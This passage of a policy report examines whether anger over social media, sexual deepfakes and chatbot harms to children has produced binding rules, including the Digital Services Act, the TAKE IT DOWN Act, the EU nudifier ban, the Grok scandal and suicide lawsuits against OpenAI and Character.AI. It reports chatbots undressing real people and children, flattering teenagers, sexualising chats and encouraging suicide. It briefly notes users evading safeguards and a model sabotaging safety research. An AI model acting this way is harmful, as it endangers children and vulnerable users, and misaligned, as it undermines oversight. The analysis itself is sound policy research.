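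Their evidence includes a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most and which was least likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition. On average, each person saw a given message a little over three times. Forcing people to choose prevented them from calling every message important.

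Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored highly and more consistently. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Focus group participants cared a lot about losing work, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem to political action.

The survey is decent evidence that these messages about extinction would make poor campaign material. The scores are relative, so a low score doesn't show that a message has no effect. The survey also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition. It tested only three messages per theme, and a single unpopular one lowered the average for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about existential risk, which suggests that people may object less to the scale of a catastrophe than to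 a vague description of it.

The nuclear freeze movement is hard to reconcile with the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, since everyone knew about Hiroshima and many people had lived through the Second World War. That is plausible, and AI so far has no equivalent to those experiences.

The survey doesn't test whether public anger leads to rules for developers, which is the most important step. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protections. Once these exist, governments could extend them to catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single agenda. They admit that the process could stop at age restrictions or parental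 controls.

Researchers could test part of this argument by showing one group messages about children and chatbots, then asking that group and a control group whether they support age limits, testing of frontier models, or rules on internal use. If the messages raised support only for age limits, that would weaken the argument.

Even if support for all three rose, legislators would still choose what to write. Love Canal suggests that it matters a great deal which drafts already exist when the public becomes angry. After years of public anger about social media, age limits and parental controls are familiar options for a legislator who needs to respond quickly to a child's death. Testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide wouldn't show whether the underlying model can help make a pathogen, so a bill would need to require that test separately.

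## What public anger at social media regulated

Social media companies have faced public anger for roughly a decade, long enough to see which complaints led to binding rules and which part of the business those rules changed. People complained mainly about privacy, election interference, addiction and harm to teenagers. Much of this stems from the companies' practice of ranking posts and videos to hold people's attention, which they then sell to advertisers.

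A ranking system predicts how likely a user is to watch, like, share or comment on each available post, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The user's reactions then become data for later predictions. The longer people stay, the more advertisements the company can show them, and the same data help advertisers choose whom to reach.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, understood that sending fewer notifications would reduce the time people spent on its platforms. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a New Mexico ruling against the company, describes an internal presentation from 2020 with an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". Recommendations also put children in danger. In an internal document from 2019,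 Meta staff reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children to abuse them, were teenagers.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health comes from social media, and the New Mexico judge accepted that family, poverty and violence matter too. But companies have the same reason to maximise attention under a law that doesn't address ranking.

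### Trafficking, privacy and elections

The first big American law of the period, FOSTA, dealt with a complaint that had little to do with feeds. Traffickers used Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried ads for sex, to sell children. Victims who sued kept losing because of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In January 2017 a Senate investigation concluded that Backpage had knowingly helped to hide the crimes. In April 2018 FOSTA removed the protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking and created a new federal offence.

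The FBI had used older laws to seize Backpage a few days before the president signed FOSTA. In 2021 Congress's auditors found only one case in which federal prosecutors had used the new offence. An appeals court read FOSTA narrowly and upheld it in 2023. The law made companies more cautious about one category of user posts (Craigslist closed its personal ads), but it didn't require any company to change a ranking system.

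Privacy came next. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, largely through a personality quiz. California passed a privacy law that June, and it took effect in January 2020. The law passed quickly in large part because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, already had a privacy measure ready for the state ballot when the scandal broke. Californians can now see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The law still lets platforms use what people do on their own services to rank their feeds.

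The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 but wasn't a response to the scandal, since the EU had adopted it two years earlier. It came closer to regulating the business model. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Meta generally needed users' consent to personalise advertising with their data. In the United States, penalties have mostly been for broken promises. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reported a far larger award to New Mexico in October 2026, also over privacy.

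Public anger over election interference led to less regulation. Senators proposed the Honest Ads Act in October 2017, after Russian operatives bought political advertisements on Facebook, but Congress did not enact it. The platforms voluntarily set up public archives of political advertisements.

### Phones, age checks and Congress

Anger about social media's effect on teenagers grew sharply in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Some contained research suggesting that Instagram made body image problems worse for some teenage girls.

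School phone bans were the easiest response. Florida passed a statewide law in 2023, and by the end of 2025 more than 30 states had laws or policies restricting phones in schools. These rules bind pupils and teachers, while the platforms lose only some attention during lessons. Researchers at the University of Birmingham compared 30 English schools and found that pupils at those that restricted phones had no better mental wellbeing than pupils at the others, though bans may well help pupils concentrate.

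States also tried to control who could open a social media account. Utah passed the first such law in March 2023, requiring age checks and parental consent, but replaced it a year later, before it took effect. Federal judges struck down similar laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025 because they restricted children's and adults' access to lawful speech. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law for the time being, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. By contrast, the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography by six votes to three in June 2025. Louisiana had required such checks since January 2023.

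Some laws regulated product design more directly. California's 2022 design code required companies to assess and reduce risks to children, but in 2024 an appeals court upheld a block on the requirement to write reports about children's exposure to harmful content, because the judges thought it would force companies to express opinions about speech. In 2024 New York and California passed laws against showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. These laws restrict how platforms rank content, though only for children. The same appeals court let California enforce most of its feed law while the case continued.

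The Kids Online Safety Act would have done something similar nationally. Its central provision, a duty of care, would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Senators introduced the bill in February 2022, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders worried about its effect on free speech and never brought it to a vote in that Congress. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, but a House version that December dropped the duty of care that the Senate had approved almost unanimously.

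### Australia's minimum age

Australia went furthest with age limits. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Children and parents face no penalties.

The companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Survey results are less impressive. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares a survey from just before the ban with one from about three months after it.

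| Children aged 10 to 15, or their parents | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child holds an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child agrees that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent feels pressure to conform to what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent did not know about the child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Under Australia's social media ban for under-16s, about a fifth of the children who would otherwise have had an account no longer did. Use fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, because people can watch a lot of social media without logging in (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). A separate study of 408 adolescents found more than 85% of under-16s still on restricted platforms (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*,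 2026). Most children in the regulator's survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

Three months is too short to judge the policy, and much of the failure was in enforcement. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't asked their age yet. The shift in what children think their friends do may matter more in the long run, because a common reason for joining is that everyone else has. But a third of parents didn't know about their child's use, which is an unwelcome result for a law meant to protect children.

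The government responded by strengthening the regulator. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a bill to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. By October the maximum was A$109.2 million and the regulator was preparing to take five platforms to court, according to *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (The News International, 2026). Even perfect enforcement would leave the feed unchanged, so teenagers would get the same ranking system when they opened an account at 16.

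### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the strongest evidence that public anger can lead to regulation of the underlying business practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in December 2020, and it has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It covers all the complaints, including those about elections, public health and the protection of minors, through one set of duties for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

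1. Each year, the company assesses the "systemic risks" that its service creates, including risks from its design and recommendation systems.
2. It takes reasonable measures against those risks, which can include changing its ranking.
3. It pays for an independent audit.
4. It gives approved researchers access to data, and offers users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These duties apply before anyone proves a particular injury, and legislators didn't have to decide in advance which feature was harmful.

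Enforcement has been slow. An early success came in 2024, when TikTok withdrew a scheme in Europe that paid users in vouchers for watching videos, just over three months after the Commission opened a case. In December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The decision concerned misleading account badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not X's ranking system.

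The Commission turned to ranking and addictive design in 2026. In February, two years after opening its investigation, it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features broke the law by pushing people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok's parent company hoped for up to $186 billion in turnover in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

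A similar finding against Instagram and Facebook followed in July. It covered autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations as well as infinite scroll, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reported that Meta would have to change key features or risk a fine in the billions of euros. In November the Commission targeted the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says the feed keeps recommending similar videos to people who watch content about sadness or body image, and criticises both TikTok's risk assessment and its measures to reduce the risk.

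Companies can respond to preliminary findings and offer changes before the Commission decides, so none of the three settles what the platforms must do. Still, the DSA lets a regulator challenge a ranking system, and no American law discussed above allows that for adults' feeds.

### The trials over addictive design

American plaintiffs found another way to challenge product design. Section 230 protects platforms from claims about users' posts, so the plaintiffs argued that features the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, were defective products. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury agreed on 25 March 2026 and found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded $6 million in damages. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge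 Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) described as resting on the services' addictive design. Meta has appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

New Mexico's case was larger. On 24 March a jury found that Meta had misled people about risks to children, violating consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The judge then held a second trial without a jury and ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category courts have long applied to pollution. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that other causes of teenagers' poor mental health did not excuse the company. A plaintiff who can show that social media contributed substantially to the harm doesn't have to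 show that it was the main cause.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, nearly three-quarters of it for treatment. That is little more than a day of Meta's 2024 revenue. He also ordered changes to the product:

- a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, as well as warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*;
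- private accounts by default for minors, and a ban on recommending them to adults they aren't connected to or letting those adults message them, as Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v Meta Matters* summarises.

These are real design changes, and the limit on hours directly restricts the attention Meta can sell. But they apply only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal. The blog post *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) points out that the judge granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms. Meta can still rank a child's feed to hold attention, though it may not recommend that child to a stranger.

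The judge's reasons for refusing stricter age checks show how little one court can do. Federal law limits data collection from children under 13. Phone companies and app stores could help confirm ages, but they weren't parties to the case. Strict checks on Meta alone would also have sent users to its competitors. The judge concluded that the regulatory solutions "lie in the executive and legislative branches".

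Most of the pressure now comes from settlements. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with a Florida teenager before what would have been the second addiction trial, and the teenager then dropped the case against Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during a trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*). The $17 billion is more than a month of Meta's revenue, enough to make executives reconsider a feature that mainly attracts teenagers. Settling also lets a company avoid a verdict that other courts could follow.

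### From scandal to rule

The delays in this table depend on the chosen starting point. They run from the Cambridge Analytica revelations of March 2018 for privacy and the DSA, from the Senate's Backpage report for FOSTA, and from the Facebook documents of September 2021 for everything else.

| Response | Delay | What it bound |
|---|---|---|
| FOSTA | 15 months to signature | Liability for some user posts |
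| Utah's first age law | 18 months to signature; never took effect | Who may hold an account |
| California's privacy law | 22 months to taking effect | Access to personal data and its sale |
| Florida's school phone law | 22 months to taking effect | Pupils' use of phones |
| California's feed law | 36 months to signature | Personalised feeds for minors |
| Australia's minimum age | 51 months to taking effect | Who may hold an account |
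| Los Angeles verdict | 54 months | Damages for harmful design |
| Digital Services Act | 65 months to taking effect | Risk assessment, design and ranking |
| Kids Online Safety Act | No law after 51 months, at the end of 2025 | Would have bound design |

The quickest responses did not regulate how platforms rank content, and those that did took at least three years. Nine cases with debatable starting dates can't establish a general rule, and Australia's age limit was slow even though it didn't regulate ranking. But the pattern makes sense, because the companies earn their money through ranking and American free speech objections are strongest there.

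### How far the comparison carries to AI

Social media could be corrected late because the harm accumulated across many users while the companies kept control of the product. Meta can change its ranking system overnight on its own servers. Late correction doesn't help a teenager who has died, but society as a whole had time to learn. It may not have that time with an engineered pandemic, or with model weights that anyone can copy.

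The pace of AI development also makes regulatory delay more harmful. The Commission took two years from opening its TikTok investigation to reach a preliminary finding. If the trend METR measured continued, models at the end of a similar investigation would be handling tasks a hundred times as long as at the start. The developer could easily have stopped using the model under investigation before the regulator finished its case.

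Lawsuits work especially badly as a model for addressing catastrophic AI risk. The Los Angeles case needed an injured person and years of internal documents about a product that millions of people used. When an AI laboratory tests carelessly, nobody has an injury to sue over until something goes wrong. The social media precedent fits liability for chatbots that harm teenagers much better, and legislators have already borrowed age limits and design duties from social media regulation for chatbot laws.

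AI politics has moved faster, however. Nearly 17 years passed between Facebook's opening to the general public and the DSA's first binding duties. California enacted SB 53 less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, without waiting for a catastrophe. Regret over social media probably helped, because legislators of both parties often say they acted too late on it.

AI developers have asked for regulation, but so did Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet regulation in 2019, and the company later ran advertisements saying the same. Brookings notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023, then told senators in May 2025 that there was no need for it. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports limits on the practice its position depends on, which is ranking content for attention at Meta and training the next model quickly at a frontier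 AI developer, increasingly with the help of its best internal model.

Frontier developers say they fear their own technology but would lose ground by slowing down alone. This gives them one reason to want binding rules, a reason Meta mostly lacked. The New Mexico judge faced a version of this competitive problem when he declined to impose a burden on Meta alone that would have sent its users elsewhere. The DSA avoids the problem by giving every very large platform the same duties.

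## Deepfake and intimate-image laws

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sex act. Few other AI harms that people complain about have led to as many laws. Most of these laws deal with deepfakes that have already been made, but since a scandal over the chatbot Grok in early 2026, governments have also begun to regulate the tools used to make them.

### From photo to victim

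Making a sexual deepfake takes almost no skill. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* ("How the EU wants to curb sexualised deepfakes"), describes an app that asks only for an email address and makes the first few pictures for free. The user uploads an ordinary portrait. An image model that has learned what bodies look like from a huge number of pictures then replaces the clothes with an invented body that fits the person's pose, skin and lighting. A girl whose classmates can't tell that the picture is fake will find little comfort in the fact that it doesn't show her real body.

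People who run these apps don't have to train their own model. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, describes tests of the ten most visited undressing sites, which together drew more than 38 million visits in October. At least two sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites also relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta.

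The user may then post the picture on a social network or a specialised website, where people can find it by searching for the victim's name. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated image online at the time. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing app next to a politician's biography or portrait.

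### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, applies to people who publish intimate images without consent and to the platforms that host them. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Its criminal part covers "knowingly publishing" such an image, whether real or synthetic, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. A fake counts if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real picture. Someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private does not commit this offence. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

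Platforms had a year to prepare for the 48-hour removal duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty broadly covers websites, apps and online services that let users post their own content. These platforms must also offer a way to report an image. An abuser can get around the rule on identical copies by generating a new picture of the same person, which the victim must then find and report separately.

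The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million if each counted as one violation. That is enough to close a small site but trivial for Meta.

In May the FTC opened a complaints website and wrote to 12 companies that offer undressing tools, telling them to comply immediately (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026)). The FTC objected that these companies gave victims no way to request removal. It did not object to the tools themselves, because the removal duty doesn't cover them. A company that only makes fake nudes could apparently satisfy that duty by adding a complaints form and responding to complaints promptly.

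In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised victims whose removal requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. Warnings and advice are weak evidence of how well the duty to remove images works, because successful removals get no publicity.

### Lawsuits and state laws

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue in federal court. They could sue anyone who knowingly produces a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, distributes it, solicits and receives it, or possesses it with intent to distribute it, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The act would go further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act by covering people who make a deepfake, even if nobody publishes it. Victims could win up to $250,000 and would have ten years to sue, but they could not use the act against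 the platforms where the images spread, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. They would also have to find out who made the deepfake, which is often the hardest part.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok. By July, the House had still not voted on it. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

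By January 2026, 47 states had a deepfake law, according to Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act*. More than 40 had criminalised distributing intimate images without consent, and 28 required disclaimers on political advertisements that use AI. A few, including Texas and California, let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Nearly all of these laws regulate what people do with images, though Minnesota tried to ban the technology that digitally undresses people.

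### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it to remove the clothes. Grok often did so publicly, and some of the people in the photos were children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

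Musk initially treated the trend as a joke, replying "perfect" when Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini. As journalists reported that users were making such images of children, he warned that those users would "suffer consequences". Masnick (2026) notes in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* that police did arrest several people, some after reports from X. Victims sued xAI, which itself sued a user.

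Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this and kept the case open. The UK's privacy regulator started its own investigation, and the European Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act.

X mostly changed filters and access. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. The same model serves users in many countries, so a limit based on location is almost certainly in the software around the model. X also restricted the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. xAI may have retrained the model too, but neither measure required it. A model that has only been filtered can still produce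 these images wherever the filter doesn't apply.

Before the scandal, X had published three annual risk reports on its service under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The duty to assess risks and the power to fine X already existed, so a lack of law explains little of what went wrong in Europe.

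### Banning the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit media of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A provider may still sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

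On the first day of the EU's ban on nudifier apps, nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still available in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis and Shultz uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard was to ask users to confirm that they had consent. Shultz told WIRED that the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

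One day is too early to call the ban a failure, but some governments were not ready. Austria's Green party complained in a press release that Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026).

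The British government also announced plans for a ban. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, asks whether it would cover general-purpose systems such as Grok. A law against tools designed to undress people in images would miss a general chatbot that does it on request, while the EU's requirement for safeguards appears to cover both. However, a broader law is harder to defend in the United States. In July, xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban. Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for Grok's behaviour, but argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the ban is badly drafted and probably unconstitutional.

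The law can hinder the safeguard tests that developers need to run. In the UK, creating an image of child sexual abuse is a crime, so a company that tests whether its model will make one risks committing that crime if the safeguard fails. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child protection organisations, carry out such checks legally. In testing for adult nudes, Mantzarlis and Shultz used an invented woman to avoid undressing a real one, but the ban concerns identifiable people, so a site's operator could say that their test proved nothing. They suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real photos that people have donated.

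The table shows which link in the chain each law binds.

| Link | Law or proposal | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model and app | EU ban | Requires safeguards before a system goes on the market |
| Model and app | UK testing proposal | Permits tests for child abuse imagery |
| App | Minnesota's ban, planned UK ban | Prohibits undressing tools |
| Person who makes the image | DEFIANCE Act, if passed | Lets the victim sue |
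| Person who publishes it | TAKE IT DOWN Act, most state laws | Makes publication a crime |
| Platform | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Requires removal within 48 hours |
| Platform | UK Online Safety Act, Digital Services Act | Require companies to assess and reduce risks |

### Whether these are developer rules

The EU ban is partly a rule for developers, since it sets a condition for releasing an AI system. The safeguards it calls for include refusal training, which changes a model's weights, classifiers that block certain pictures, and systems that detect abuse. A company can probably comply with filters alone, in which case the ban works much like the hypothetical voice-cloning law described earlier, because the product blocks requests without any change to the model.

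The UK proposal would change how developers can test their models, but it would permit testing rather than require it. It would remove an obstacle for careful companies, though careless ones could ignore it. The same approach could help outside researchers who risk legal trouble when they probe models for other dangers.

Neither measure does much about internal use. The amended AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption makes sense for fake nudes, because a picture that never leaves the laboratory harms almost nobody, but a model that sabotages safety research could do its damage inside the laboratory.

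The EU ban also shows that one kind of AI rule does not necessarily lead to another. Legislators responded to public anger about one product with the ban, but the same deal delayed the EU's much broader rules on "high-risk" AI, some of which were due to start in August 2026 (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*). Those rules mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay probably has little effect on catastrophic risk.

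### The open-weight limit

All these laws work best when a company runs the model. X could restrict Grok within days because every request went through computers that X or xAI controlled. Nobody has that control over an open-weight image model, which a user can retrain on pornography and run without filters.

Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by contrast, argues that open-source developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. Both positions are reasonable, but both leave a problem when someone removes a careful developer's safeguards. Holding the developer liable might discourage anyone from publishing model weights, but the person who removed the safeguards can be held liable only if they can be found.

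Regulators can still make commercial undressing sites harder to run. These sites depend on search engines, advertisements, app stores and payment companies to reach and charge customers. Shultz and colleagues propose duties for several of these intermediaries, and the European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. Restricting the sites could greatly reduce the number of victims, since most teenagers who want a fake nude won't set up their own model. But the same approach would do very little against someone who uses an open-weight model to help build a biological weapon, because that person doesn't need customers or advertisements.

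### If everyone complied

If every undressing site closed and every image model refused to make fake nudes, thousands of people would be spared a humiliating and sometimes dangerous form of abuse. The most capable models would still be just as good at finding software flaws, explaining laboratory procedures and working for hours without supervision, because safeguards against nudity do not measure or limit these abilities. A frontier developer whose model produced only text and code would have to change almost nothing.

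Supporters of these laws could reply that the benefits are indirect, because regulators learn to investigate AI companies and companies get used to testing before release. There is some evidence that regulators are learning. Ofcom planned its own audit of X and Grok for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it managed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. It also has legal powers to demand information and can seek fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Experience with one investigation should make a regulator better at the next.

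But Ofcom's investigation has been slow. By its October update, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had reached no provisional findings about Grok. It had found a separate fault that let accounts without a verified age see some pornography on X. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

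The evidence for a habit of testing is weaker. The EU ban gives companies a reason to test their safeguards, since they can't otherwise know whether those safeguards are adequate, but it had been in force for only three days by 5 December. X already had a legal duty to assess risks before the scandal, and the three reports it produced left out Grok. Better evidence would be a developer extending its tests from abuse imagery to dangerous capabilities, or a regulator moving experienced staff from work on abuse imagery to work on dangerous capabilities.

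This is most plausible in the EU, because the Commission also supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its staff may learn a lot from its requests to Apple, Google and Meta about how undressing tools spread, but this work gives them little practice in judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

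## Laws on children and chatbots

The harm that parents allege chatbots cause usually builds up over weeks or months. A lonely or anxious teenager starts confiding in a chatbot, which agrees, sympathises and remembers, and the teenager talks less to other people. According to the lawsuits, some of these conversations turned sexual, and in others the chatbot encouraged suicide or failed to steer the teenager towards help.

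The products include general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children".

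OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them may well have had suicidal thoughts before they opened the app, so the figure does not measure how often ChatGPT makes such thoughts worse.

### Raine v. OpenAI

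Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his anxiety. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt.

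They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It remembered personal details by default, used the language of a close friend, and flattered users. They also blame changes in OpenAI's instructions. Until May 2024 the company told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The company then said ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation", though it should also encourage people to seek support. In February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

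The Raines claim that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn users. They bring each claim under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. They want damages and a court order for better safeguards. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

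In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with similar ones so that one court could handle shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. In October the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which Tech Justice Law expected to join the others (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

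### The Character.AI cases

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case of this kind in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of emotional and sometimes sexual conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app could count as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

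More families sued, including that of Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died within a year (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury would decide in Garcia's case whether the design was defective. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025.

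### What the laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it may include general assistants. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or internal research. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

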